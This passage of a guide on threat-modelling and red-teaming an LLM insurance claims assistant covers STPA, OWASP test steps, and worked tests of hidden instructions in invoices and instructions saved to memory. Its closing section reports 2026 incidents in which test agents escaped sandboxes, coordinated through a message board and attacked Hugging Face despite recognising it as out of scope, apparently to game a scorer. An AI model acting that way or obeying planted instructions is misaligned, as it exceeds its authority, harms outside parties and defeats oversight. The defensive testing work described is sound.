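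OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) includes many of these harms in testing. It covers the operator's security and users' safety and trust. OWASP tells testers to take the position of an affected user as well as an attacker, and to look for harmful content, biased answers and misinformation, including errors that the model makes unprompted. It agrees that STRIDE leaves out many social harms, and advises teams to consult people from the groups a system serves, who may recognise an unfair answer that an engineer would miss.

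### System-theoretic process analysis

The most developed method for working back from harm is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which safety engineers use in fields such as aviation. It assumes that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified.

Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensors on the legs. Unfolding the legs produced false touchdown signals, which the software requirements did not mention. The software responded to the signals as designed and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

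STPA has four steps:

1. *Define losses and hazards.* A loss involves something that people value, such as a life, money or private information. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. It should be something the designers can influence. They can prevent a chemical plant from releasing toxic gas, for instance, but cannot control the wind that carries it towards a town. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint, such as "the plant must not release toxic gas".
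2. *Draw the control structure.* The team draws each person or program that controls something, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. Every controller acts on its own picture of the situation, and that picture can be wrong.
3. *Find unsafe control actions.* The team asks how each command could cause a hazard. Someone might fail to give it, give it when they should not, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. The context matters, because braking is necessary when an aircraft lands and dangerous when it takes off.
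4. *Find causal scenarios.* The team works out why a controller might give an unsafe command, for instance because of missing feedback or a faulty requirement. It also asks why a safe command might have no effect.

Unlike a data flow diagram, the control structure uses arrows to show who has authority over what and how they learn the results. STPA considers the worst case without estimating how likely it is, which fits Microsoft's advice to rank threats by impact first.

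Leveson and Thomas report that, in every comparison they mention, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more. They also say it took far fewer resources. But they developed the method, and their handbook gives few details of these comparisons. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which applies STPA to AI-assisted safety tools, describes the resources the method requires as the main obstacle to its wider use. The insurer should try STPA on one boundary before committing to a full analysis.

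### A warning system for premature babies

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three AI systems. One was a model under development in the Netherlands to warn doctors that a premature baby may be about to develop sepsis, before they suspect it. Doctors then order tests and decide on treatment. The lead author spoke to the model's developer and a data scientist, studied a published paper on the project and worked through the four steps of STPA.

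The losses included death or injury, wasted time, damage to a doctor's reputation and breaches of privacy. Working back from death or injury, the researchers identified a hazard in which the doctor misdiagnoses the baby. One cause is that the doctor does not understand why the alarm went off and orders the wrong test. An audit of the model's accuracy or fairness could give acceptable results and still miss this hazard, because the harm occurs when a doctor misreads or overtrusts an imperfect alert.

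Drawing the control structure also showed that the model effectively controls doctors if their hospital requires them to act on its alerts, even though its designers describe it as an aid. The insurer could have the same problem if it judges handlers by how quickly they clear the assistant's recommendations.

The researchers checked their hazards against the literature and with experts, but did not have another team analyse the same system by a different method. Their study shows that STPA can find important hazards outside the model, but not how many it finds compared with other approaches, or whether using it made any baby safer.

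### Tracing a wrong refusal

The insurer can now apply STPA to its third boundary. The losses are customers' trust and the money the claimant should have received. The hazard is that the insurer has told someone with a valid claim that the policy does not cover it. In the worst case, the claimant believes the refusal and drops the claim.

The command to examine is the assistant's refusal email.

| How the command could go wrong | In the claims assistant |
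|---|---|
| Given when it should not be | The assistant refuses a claim that the policy covers |
| Not given when needed | A claimant hears nothing and pays for repairs, expecting the insurer to refund them |
| Given at the wrong time | The assistant refuses a claim before the customer's latest policy change reaches the document store |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Does not apply, because a refusal is a single message |

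In the first row, a customer knocks a tin of paint over her carpet and claims £380. Her basic policy excludes accidental damage, but she has paid for an add-on that covers it. The search finds the exclusion because its wording is close to her email. It misses the add-on, which is in a separate document titled "Extended home cover". The model receives only the exclusion and writes a polite refusal that quotes a real clause.

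The design is at fault because it lets the assistant refuse a claim when it doesn't have the customer's whole contract. As with the Mars lander, no component has broken down. The search returned a relevant passage, and the model interpreted it correctly.

The team can find other causes of the same refusal. The index might contain last year's contract, or the search might match Welsh emails poorly with English clauses. Rismani and colleagues also warn about changes that outpace existing safeguards, so a model update from the supplier is another possible cause. Even if the assistant passes the claim to a handler, the handler might approve its draft refusal without opening the policy.

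Feedback is also missing. The insurer learns of a wrong refusal only if the claimant disputes it, and a claimant who overestimates the assistant is unlikely to do so. The team adds a threat to the list:

> T7: An honest claimant whose add-on covers their loss can send a claim for which the assistant retrieves only the general exclusion and wrongly tells them they are not covered. This costs the claimant money, damages customers' trust and makes the insurer's claim decisions less accurate.

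The team lists T7's actor as "honest claimant, no attacker". Controls on payments and outgoing data do not help, because a refusal moves no money and may reveal nothing private. To prevent T7, the software could fetch the customer's complete contract by policy number instead of searching for similar passages. To detect it, handlers could reassess the refused claims the team already plans to sample, without first seeing the assistant's decision.

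Microsoft also suggests having AI systems signal uncertainty where people use them for important decisions. That could help a handler decide which claims to read closely. It would help the claimant less, because they would have to work out whether the refusal was right. It would not help in the paint case, where the assistant has a clear exclusion to apply and no sign that anything is missing.

If these measures still leave too many wrong refusals, Microsoft's advice to rethink the feature applies. Suppose the assistant refuses 2,000 claims a month and 3% of those refusals are wrong, which affects 60 people. If handlers decided those 2,000 claims instead, at five minutes each, the work would take about 167 hours a month, slightly more than one full-time employee's hours. The insurer could keep fast automatic payments and have handlers make every refusal. To discourage them from simply agreeing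 with it, the software could show handlers the claim and contract before the assistant's recommendation.

### Should safety and security share a list?

Many security specialists would rather keep T7 off their list because they may be unable to maintain a list that includes every way an assistant could mislead, offend or disadvantage someone. They also worry about who would be responsible for addressing these harms. A security engineer can block forged emails but may not know how to test for bias, and Microsoft's description of threat modelling as a shared responsibility does not settle who must act. OWASP accepts that separate expert teams may need to handle these subjects.

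STPA gives the list some structure. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten top-level hazards and tracing each unsafe action to at least one of them. The insurer's seven threats fit under its three boundaries. T5 concerns data, T7 concerns refusals and the others concern payments, including T3, which makes wrongful payments harder to trace. The number of causes has no such limit, so the list can still grow long. The structure also works best for a system with a narrow purpose. Doshi and colleagues think it is hard to state precise safety requirements for general-purpose agents.

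Tracing a harm to its causes can also make responsibility clearer. Rismani and colleagues use the control structure to separate failures in data, in the model and in how people use it. For T7, the insurer could make the document team responsible for ensuring that contracts are complete, the product manager for deciding whether the assistant may refuse claims, and the head of claims for checking samples. Each team can do its own tests while working from the same list.

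Separate lists are also risky because a control for one threat can make another worse. A security team judged only on wrongful payments might tell the assistant to refuse any doubtful claim, which would reduce losses from T1 but increase wrong refusals under T7. The team is more likely to notice this conflict before making the change if both threats are on one list. Slides on STPA from INCOSE, an association of systems engineers, likewise include both accidental and intentional losses.

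A shared list still reflects its writers' priorities. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that analysts' values affect which losses they include, and suggest having several different analysts compare results. If only the insurer's managers choose the losses, they may put mistaken payouts first and forget money wrongly withheld. The insurer should include complaints staff and some claimants when it draws up the list.

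## Starting from tests, and how findings change the threat list

The insurer's seven threats came from reasoning about the assistant, and nobody has yet tried to carry one out. Some practitioners would start with tests instead, sending the assistant doctored invoices in the first week and building the threat list from the results.

The reason to start from tests is that nobody designed a language model's responses one by one. An engineer can read the payment software's code and learn that it rejects automatic payments over £500, but can't learn from any code or document whether the model will obey a particular sentence in an invoice. Someone has to send the invoice and find out. Even people who set out to break a model are poor at predicting what will work. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, collected 194,331 different attacks that players wrote for a hacking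 game, and only 10,935 of them (5.6%) succeeded, though some players were probably just exploring. Knowing a model's specifications would not have helped much with prediction either, since larger models were not meaningfully more secure than smaller ones, and the two most capable models ranked only eighth and fourteenth for security.

Tests also expose faults in the ordinary software around a model. OWASP describes attacks on Microsoft's Copilot that were released at the Black Hat security conference in 2024. They mostly exploited weak search permissions to reach sensitive data, rather than targeting the model. A design document shows the intended permissions, which may differ from those the system has.

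The drawback is that the team needs something to run. If the insurer learns from a test that the assistant should never have been able to make payments, it has already built the payment tool. It can reduce the wasted work by testing the rented model with a rough prototype before building anything else.

### From scoping to report

OWASP's red teaming guide gives a strategy in eight steps:

1. *Scope.* Choose which applications to test by how much damage they could do.
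2. *Consult.* Agree with legal, risk and security staff on what to measure, what result is acceptable and whom to tell about problems.
3. *Choose the type of test.* Decide how much the testers will know about the system.
4. *Set objectives*, such as getting customer data out.
5. *Model the threats.*
6. *Reconnoitre.* Find out how the model and application work.
7. *Attack.*
8. *Report* the risks, with recommended fixes.

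The threat model comes before the first attack, so even OWASP's testers begin with a provisional list. How much modelling to do first remains in dispute. OWASP has since published a *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, listed among the new releases in its *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*. The manual comes closer to putting tests first. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to it, testers investigate the running system before they map its entry points and boundaries. For instance, they might infer a model's family from how it refuses unsafe requests. The manual was still open for public comment in July 2026.

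For step three, OWASP advises that complete outsiders may not be the best testers of a system deeply integrated into a business. The insurer's testers should attack as a claimant would, with only an email account, but they should read the logs afterwards because otherwise they would see only whether a payment arrived.

OWASP's advice on reconnaissance includes finding out the number of layers in the model, which is of little use to a company that rents its model. The insurer's testers would learn more by sending ordinary emails and noting what the replies reveal, such as mentions of past claims or the names of the assistant's tools.

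During the attack, OWASP has testers examine the model, the safeguards around it, the wider system and the people who use it. For T1, the hidden instruction in an attachment, they would check whether the model obeys the instruction, whether a filter removes it, whether the payment software refuses the request, and whether a handler reviewing payments would notice. The results help the team decide where to put a control.

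### Turning a threat into a test

T1 describes what could happen, but a tester also needs to know exactly what to send and how to recognise success. Bazinska and colleagues propose a format for this, the threat snapshot, which records a single call to the model. One call is enough because the application sends the model everything it needs each time, so anyone with a copy of that input can recreate the moment of attack without running the whole application.

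| Part of the snapshot | What it contains | T1 |
|---|---|---|
| Application state | What the agent does, the step it has reached, and the full input the model receives at that step | The assistant has an invoice for a £90 phone repair and the policy, and is about to decide |
| Attack insertion | A procedure that puts the attack into that input | Add a hidden line to the invoice's text |
| Rule for judging success | A procedure that scores the output from 0 to 1 | 1 if the model requests more than £90, otherwise 0 |

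A snapshot also records the attacker's goal and whether the attack is direct or indirect. Testers run the attack several times and average the scores. If the scoring rule gives only 0 or 1, as in the table, the average is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the goal.

Testers need to define a successful attack carefully. Bazinska and colleagues say that an attacker has exploited a model when its output differs from what it would normally be, but a model's output also varies when nobody is attacking it. OWASP similarly says that if a system is right more than 90% of the time, testers may struggle to tell its ordinary mistakes from an attacker's work. The insurer's testers should therefore also run each invoice without the hidden line and compare the results.

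Testers should also judge success by what the system did. OWASP's *AI security testing*, part of the AI Exchange, recommends looking for downstream effects where possible instead of scanning the model's text. For T1, testers would check whether the payment system received a request.

### Ten agents and 34 models

Bazinska and colleagues used snapshots to compare how well different models resist attack. They made 30 snapshots from ten invented agents, including a travel planner, a legal assistant and a chatbot with a long-term memory. Each agent came in three versions: one with minimal security instructions, one with stronger instructions, and one with the minimal instructions plus a check in which the same model judged whether something was wrong.

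The attacks came from 947 people who played the game against one of seven models, assigned at random. The researchers resubmitted every successful attack to all seven models and kept the 210 with the best average results, 21 for each agent. They then ran these on 34 models, five times per attack and version, which comes to 3,150 scored outputs for each model. A model's vulnerability score *V* is an average of averages, where *s* is the score of one output:

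*V* = mean over snapshots of [ mean over attacks of ( mean over five runs of *s* ) ]

A lower score is better. Models that can reason, or work through a problem before answering, were generally more secure with reasoning switched on, except for the smallest ones. The researchers note that others drew the opposite conclusion from an earlier public competition. Models with private weights mostly did better than freely downloadable ones, but suppliers of the private models may add filters, so this partly compares finished products with bare models.

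The most useful result for anyone planning a test is that the 210 selected attacks scored 0.56 on average, while the weaker ones that the researchers released to the public averaged 0.18. An insurer that tested its assistant with only weak attacks could overestimate its security by a factor of about three.

The ranking of models deserves less weight. It covers models available in 2025, and people wrote the attacks against only seven of them. The others may look more secure because nobody adapted an attack to them. Most of the researchers work for Lakera, a company that sells AI security, though two are from the UK's AI Security Institute. In the tests, a model's security also depended on the type of task, so an insurer choosing a model should compare candidates on snapshots of its own threats.

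Snapshots insert the attack directly into the model's input, so they skip the rest of the application, including the insurer's mail reader and any filters. Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge that a snapshot cannot show how likely a search is to retrieve a planted document. OWASP's approach is better for the threat list. Testers send the attack along the route that untrusted data takes, through the same filters. To test T4, the poisoned policy document, they would upload a false clause through a broker's account, check that the search finds it, and then see whether the assistant applies it. Because they check each step, they can tell which one stopped a failed attack.

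### What an entry records

Once test results start to arrive, the list needs to include more than threat statements. The table shows T1 before the first test.

| Field | What it holds | T1 before testing |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The threat in one sentence | Hidden instruction in an attachment leads to a payment that is not due |
| Actor | Who could do it | A single customer; a fraud ring |
| Entry point | Where the attack gets in | Inbox |
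| Harm | What the insurer or a customer loses | Up to £500 per payment |
| Rating | How serious it is, with a date | Low for a customer, high for a ring |
| Controls | Measures planned or in place | £500 limit in place; check on approvals planned |
| Tests | Attacks, rule for success, runs, successes and versions | None |
| Status | One of the six states below | Open |
| Owner | The person who must get it fixed | Payments manager |
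| History | Each change, with its reason | Added from the system description |

OWASP tells testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as the live system. The team can show it did this only if it records these details with each result. It should also record the steps to reproduce a finding and how often the attack worked, since a single "pass" or "fail" leaves out most of what testers learned.

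| State | Meaning | Who can set it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Someone has reported the threat but nobody has checked it | Anyone |
| Open | The threat applies, and its controls are missing or unproven | A tester or the owner |
| Controlled | Controls are in place and the latest tests met the agreed limit | The owner, with a tester who did not build the fix |
| Accepted | A manager has agreed to bear the remaining risk until a set date | The manager who answers for the loss |
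| Struck out | The threat cannot happen here or would do no harm | The whole team |
| Merged | Another entry covers it | The owners of both entries |

The last four states count as closed. Opening an entry should be easier than closing one, because an unnecessary entry takes the team a few minutes, while a missing one may cost the insurer money. The team also has to set the limit for "controlled" before testing starts. Otherwise, someone under pressure to launch can see a 3% success rate and choose a limit that allows it.

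A threat stays on the list after the team adds controls for it, and the team reruns its test after every relevant change. The claims assistant's model still tends to follow instructions in its input, and the controls stop only some of the consequences, whereas a fix in ordinary software can remove the faulty code for good. A developer who later simplifies the mail reader could also undo a fix without knowing why it was there. According to NeuralTrust, the new OWASP manual takes the same approach, with successful attacks going into the automated tests that run when developers change the software.

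These tests can become less useful if developers see the same 20 invoices every month, because they may end up with a filter that stops those 20 and little else. Bazinska and colleagues kept their best attacks out of the public dataset, partly so that companies could not tune models to them. The insurer's testers can likewise withhold some invoices from the developers and vary the wording of the rest.

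### How a finding changes the list

A finding can change the list in several ways, and the same rules apply whichever starting point the team used.

| What testers found | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A harm that no entry covers | Add a threat | An instruction meant for one claim affects another customer's claim |
| One entry covers attacks that need different controls | Split it | Software can remove invisible text from an invoice but not a lie in plain sight |
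| One control would stop two listed threats, and the harm is the same | Merge them | Two entries describe the same forged email, one from a handler and one from a manager |
| Someone else can carry out the attack, or by another route | Change the actor or entry point | A stranger can add a document to a claim by quoting its number |
| The attack works more or less often than expected, or does more or less damage | Change the rating | The £500 limit turns out to apply to each payment instead of each claim |
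| The system has a feature that the team thought it lacked | Reopen a closed entry | A software update has given the assistant a tool that runs scripts |
| Data took a route that nobody had drawn | Redraw the diagram | Approvals reach the claims database by email |

A threat list with a separate entry for every wording of a hidden instruction would be impossible to maintain. Two attacks belong in one entry if they have the same actor, route and harm, and the same controls would stop both.

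When an attack fails, the team has to know why. The model may have ignored the instruction, a filter may have removed it, or the mail reader may have been unable to open the file. In the last case, the test provides no evidence about the threat. OWASP also wants testers to report which categories of threat they did not test, and treats those gaps as findings. On the insurer's list, the team should therefore mark an entry without a result as "untested" instead of leaving it blank.

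### When to start a new cycle

OWASP advises testing regularly, and at least before a system goes live. When it announced its red teaming guide, OWASP (2025) also stressed continual oversight, arguing that no AI model is ever really finished or secure. A team can easily postpone tests that are only due "regularly", so it should also agree on events that start a new cycle.

| Trigger | Example | What to look at first |
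|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier replaces the version that the insurer rents | Every test that depends on the model's behaviour |
| Prompt | A developer shortens the standing instructions | Threats that those instructions help to prevent |
| Document source | Repair firms can now upload price lists | The diagram, then T4 |
| Tool | The assistant gains access to a booking system | The diagram, then the struck-out entries |
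| Policy | The insurer raises the limit from £500 to £1,000 | Ratings, because the attack is now worth more |
| Outside incident | Another insurer loses money to a new attack | Whether any entry covers it, then a test that imitates it |

A new model is the trigger the insurer is most likely to miss, because a supplier may change a hosted model without the insurer doing anything. The insurer should ask for a fixed version or for notice of changes. It can't assume that a more capable replacement will be safer, given how the two most capable models ranked in the comparison by Bazinska and colleagues.

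A trigger does not always require a full round. If the insurer raises the payment limit, the team may only need to revise the ratings, because the model behaves as before. Deciding how many tests are enough is harder. For attacks that mislead a model with false data, OWASP tells testers to keep searching for as long as the relevant attacker would be able and willing to.

### The first cycle

The insurer's testers set up a copy of the assistant with the same model version, instructions, tools and permissions as the live one, except that payments go to a dummy account. They first check that the £500 limit blocks an ordinary request for £600. OWASP recommends this kind of check because testers otherwise can't tell a control that never worked from one that an attacker has beaten.

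For T1, the testers write 20 invoices for a £90 repair, each with a different hidden line, and send each invoice ten times. They count any payment above £90 as a successful attack. The assistant overpays in 14 of the 200 runs (7%). It never overpays when they send the same invoices without the hidden lines.

In 11 of the 14 successes, the hidden line contained a claim that a manager had approved the payment, and in the other three it contained a claim that an assessor had confirmed the amount. The team keeps both versions in one entry because the actor, route and harm are the same.

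The 7% success rate is well below the one in eight at which a fraud ring breaks even. But one invoice worked in six of its ten runs, and a ring would keep using that invoice. Ten runs are too few to establish the invoice's true success rate, so the team leaves the rating for a ring at high.

Between the attacks, the testers send 40 ordinary claims from other invented customers to check that the assistant still does its job. OWASP calls this positive testing. One claim includes an invoice that lists parts and labour adding up to £210 but gives the total as £310. The assistant should query it, but it pays £310.

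The log shows why. The prompt for that claim contained a case note saying that the repair firm's invoices were already approved and needed no checking. The assistant had saved the note during one of the attacks on T1. It had paid that attacker only the £90 that was due, so by the rule for T1 the attack had failed. Had the testers looked only at that score, they would have counted the run in the insurer's favour. The team adds a threat:

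> T8: A dishonest repair firm can put an instruction in an invoice that reaches the claims inbox, and the assistant saves the instruction as a case note. The assistant then pays the firm's later invoices without checking them, including those submitted by other customers, so the insurer loses money and its claim decisions become less accurate.

Memory had appeared as a weak spot in both the diagram and the catalogues, but nobody had added it to the threat list or expected an attack on one payment to leave anything there. The team redraws the memory arrows to show that text from one customer's claim can enter another customer's prompt.

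T8 also complicates the team's testing. A note left over from one run can affect the next, so the 200 runs may not be independent. The testers check the logs and find the note in none of the 14 successful runs. Clearing the memory before each run would have avoided the problem, but it would also have hidden T8. From now on, they clear it before each run when testing T1 but not when testing T8.

The developers make two changes. First, the mail reader now turns each attachment into an image and reads the text from that, so the assistant receives only text that a person could see. Second, the payment software looks up any approval that a request mentions, and the assistant no longer has permission to record approvals. The second change is the fix already planned for T2, the forged email from a handler. To test it, the testers bypass the model and try to record an approval using the assistant's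 account, and the database rejects the attempt. They learn more from this than they would from hundreds of forged emails, because the result doesn't depend on how the model interprets a message.

They then retest T1, running the original 20 invoices and ten new ones with tiny or faint print ten times each. The assistant overpays in 0 of 300 runs. This meets the limit the team set in advance, though it does not prove that the true rate is zero.

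| Threat | Before the first cycle | After the first cycle |
|---|---|---|
| T1: hidden instruction | Open, untested | Controlled; 14 of 200 before the fix, 0 of 300 after |
| T2: forged approval | Open, untested | Controlled; the database refuses the assistant's approvals |
| T3: untraceable payment | Open, untested | Open; prompt logging worked in the test copy but is not yet live |
| T4: poisoned policy document | Open, untested | Open, untested |
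| T5: data leaving through a link | Open, untested | Open, untested |
| T6: bribed handler | Open, untested | Open, untested |
| T7: wrong refusal | Open, untested | Open, untested |
| T8: instruction saved to memory | Not on the list | Open; seen once |

### The second cycle

The second cycle starts from the right-hand column. T8 is open, and the new mail reader is a change that needs new tests.

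T8 takes two steps, so the testers write a snapshot for each. In the first, an invoice carries a visible line in small print saying that insurers treat the firm's invoices as approved. The attack succeeds if the assistant saves this as a note, which it does in 12 of 150 runs (8%). In the second, the note is already in memory and another customer sends an invoice with a wrong total. The assistant fails to query the total in 60 of 100 runs.

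Bazinska and colleagues suggest scoring such a chain by its weakest step, which here would give 8%. They call this a lower bound on the overall risk because an attacker may have other routes. For this route alone, however, 8% is the maximum. The whole chain works in about 60% of the 8% of attempts where the first step succeeds, or about 4.8% of all attempts. That figure doesn't measure the full damage, since a single saved note can affect every later invoice from the firm.

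The developers change the memory writer to save only the claim number, date, amount and outcome, all copied from the claims database. They also delete the old notes, and the testers confirm that no copy of them still appears in any prompt. The testers then repeat the first step, and the assistant saves the instruction in 0 of 150 runs.

The second step has not improved. If an attacker found another way to put a note into memory, the assistant would probably still obey it more often than not. The team records this in the entry for T8 so that anyone who later wants to restore free-text notes knows that doing so would bring back the threat.

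The team reruns T1's test because the memory has changed, and sees no overpayment in 100 runs. It records this result separately from the earlier 300 runs because those tested a different version of the system.

The testers also send 60 ordinary claims, and the assistant wrongly refuses three. In each, the new mail reader misread the date on a photographed invoice, which put the damage outside the period of cover. The fix for T1 had introduced this error, and the first cycle's retest missed it because it included no ordinary claims. The team considers a new entry but widens T7 instead, because the harm is the same and handlers would still detect it mainly by reassessing a sample of refusals.

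| Threat | After the second cycle | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| T1: hidden instruction | Controlled | 0 of 100 with the new memory |
| T2: forged approval | Controlled | Same check passed again |
| T3: untraceable payment | Open | Prompt logging now live but untested there |
| T4: poisoned policy document | Open, untested | Nothing |
| T5: data leaving through a link | Open, untested | Nothing |
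| T6: bribed handler | Open, untested | Nothing |
| T7: wrong refusal | Open | Now covers misread documents; 3 of 60 ordinary claims wrongly refused |
| T8: instruction saved to memory | Controlled | Instruction saved in 12 of 150 runs before the fix, 0 of 150 after |

### Testers' habits

After two cycles, the insurer has detailed figures for doctored invoices and none for brokers, links or bribery. A threat list built from tests reflects what the testers know how to do, which in this case was hiding text in a PDF. NIST, quoted in Promptfoo's *OWASP Red Teaming*, ties the quality of a red team's results to the team's background and expertise.

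In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed the research and recent industry exercises. They found red-teaming valuable, but thought that presenting it as a solution to every possible risk came close to "security theater". The improvements they proposed included a bank of questions to guide future exercises.

Adding more testers has limited value when they all have the same goal, because they will find many ways to reach it but have no reason to look for a different harm. The 947 players in the hacking game produced a great variety of attacks, but the researchers had already chosen the ten agents and told the players what to aim for. The insurer would gain more from two or three testers with different jobs. A broker would know how to make a false clause look routine, and a claims handler would recognise a wrong refusal that a security tester might take for a correct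 one.

Findings also depend partly on luck. The testers found T8 only because an ordinary claim happened to involve the right repair firm and an incorrect invoice. With different ordinary claims, the first cycle would have ended with T1 controlled and a false note still in the assistant's memory.

The other starting points are the best protection against both problems, because they give testers targets they would not have chosen. None of the threats T3 to T7 came from sending the assistant a doctored invoice. For the third cycle, the team should begin with the rows marked "untested" and ask a broker to help with T4. T6 needs a different kind of test, in which a handler agrees to approve a few false claims and the insurer checks whether anyone notices.

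## Whether the AI model counts as a threat actor

Each of the eight entries on the insurer's threat list names a person, rather than the assistant, as the threat actor. Examples include the dishonest claimant in T1 and the bribed handler in T6. Even T7, a wrong refusal, lists an honest claimant as the actor. Practitioners disagree about whether the model should also be listed as an actor.

The actor view counts the model itself as a threat actor. It appears in Models-As-Threat-Actors (MATA), a method that the British security company NCC Group published in 2024, and in OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide*, which widens the word "adversary" to include the model. Other practitioners take the deputy view, which treats the model as an unreliable component that people manipulate. Security engineers have long called such a component a confused deputy, meaning a program that has certain powers for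 good reasons and is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. On this view, the actor in T1 is still the claimant, and the insurer should respond by giving the assistant less power.

The assistant clearly has the access of a threat actor. The argument is over whether it has anything like a goal.

### The NCC method

nccdavid (2024), in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, explains the method through an example instead of numbering its steps, but a team can follow it in this order:

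1. *Draw the system around the model.* The example has a server with protected data, an internal interface to that server, and a public interface for users. The model can reach the internal interface, and the public one passes it users' text.
2. *Record the model's roles.* It can be an asset, a control and a threat actor at the same time.
3. *Go through four attack scenarios*, asking what an attacker could achieve through the model in each.
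4. *List the kinds of attack that could bring each scenario about.* The article describes about two dozen.
5. *Restrict the model.* Give it nothing that the team would not give a threat actor, and have ordinary software check what it produces.

The model in the claims assistant has all three roles. It is an asset because an attacker might want its standing instructions and computing time. It is a control when the insurer relies on it to flag a suspicious invoice. It is a potential threat actor because it can request payments, look up records and send email.

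| Scenario | What the attacker wants | In the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged access through the model | Data or functions that the public interface blocks | The assistant can look up any customer's record, but a claimant cannot |
| Poisoned responses | To change what the model tells other users | T4, through a policy document; T8, through a case note |
| Poisoned training data | To change the model itself | The supplier has to prevent this |
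| Compromise of the model's own assets | Its secrets, tools or computing power | The standing instructions, the payment tool, the supplier's bill |

All four scenarios involve an outside attacker. nccdavid argues that designers should plan as if the model were hostile, because attackers can use known attacks to reach everything the model can reach. This argument doesn't depend on the model having goals of its own, so the advice is very close to the deputy view and to David C's suggestion that designers assume the attacker has direct access to a system's tools.

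The method would end automatic payments if followed strictly, because nccdavid would restrict a model to what its end user may do, and claimants may not pay themselves. The article concedes that the safest design, a model that only takes in and returns text, is too limited to last.

As a compromise, nccdavid suggests splitting the work between two models. One takes trusted requests and can use tools. The other reads untrusted material and has no important tools. Ordinary software shows the second model's output directly to the user, so the first model never receives it. This works well for a summary of product reviews. It is harder for insurance claims, because the decision to pay depends on the invoice's contents. The insurer could have the second model extract only an amount and a date, and have software check the format of each. This would block hidden instructions but not a false amount.

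The deputy view also has a practical argument behind it. OWASP warns that security reviews become difficult when a team treats "the AI" as a single component, and that findings about a model do not automatically apply to the application around it. A company that rents a hosted model is still responsible for its own tool permissions. The insurer can't retrain its supplier's model, but it can change a tool permission the same day.

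### Manipulated, mistaken or overreaching

The dispute is hard to follow because people use "the model as threat actor" for three different situations.

| Case | What happens | In the claims assistant | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated model | Someone else's text steers the model towards that person's goal | T1, T5, T8 | Send an attack |
| Mistaken model | The model has a wrong or incomplete picture and acts on it | T7 | Send an ordinary claim with a known right answer |
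| Overreaching model | The model takes a step beyond its authority because the step helps to finish its task | Not yet on the list | Send an ordinary claim that it cannot settle within the rules |

MATA covers mistaken models as well as manipulated ones. nccdavid gives the example of a model that shuts down a factory when conditions threaten workers' lives. A malfunctioning model and a malicious one could both fail to stop the machines, and the remedy is the same. Ordinary sensors check for known dangerous conditions, and a failsafe halts production whatever the model outputs. Using one label for both cases is convenient for designers but a drawback for testers, because an attack, a routine claim and an unfinishable claim test for different things.

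The security technologist Bruce Schneier calls overreach "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The term brings to mind a wish granted in a way that nobody wanted. "Genie" is a better name than "actor" or "deputy" for a system that pursues its user's goal too far. Overreach was the least documented of the three cases when MATA appeared in 2024, but that changed with incidents that three organisations discovered in July 2026.

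### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI had assigned them ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. It ran the tasks in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and left off its usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities.

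Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. They found that a shared service for installing software let them exchange messages and, through previously unknown flaws, reach the internet.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. The instructions had made clear that only the specified flaw counted. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as out of scope but joined anyway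 because they expected it to help the group cheat.

That is overreach, and it is hard to explain on the deputy view, since no outsider was steering the agents. They weren't acting on a grudge against Hugging Face either. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's report describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks, whereas Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. On either account, their goal was to pass a test. They wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so breaking into Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

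Some of the agents look more like confused deputies. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one that paused after noting in its reasoning that the user had not asked for an attack on an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. A threat model that covered only human manipulators would have missed this manipulation by another agent. Other agents refused to take part, so the tendency to overreach varies even among copies of the same model.

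The investigation was limited because Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and relied on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI also had findings that should have changed its threat model sooner. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led staff to the evaluation, and they decided it did not need to stop. When a security team dealt with a compromised service in early July, its leaders did not understand the significance of the messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on these missed signals. Each finding stayed with the people who made it, and none became an entry in a threat list with an assigned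 owner.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs, the earliest in April, in which a Claude model got into the real systems of three organisations. The models were looking for a piece of hidden information in a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told them in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation company.

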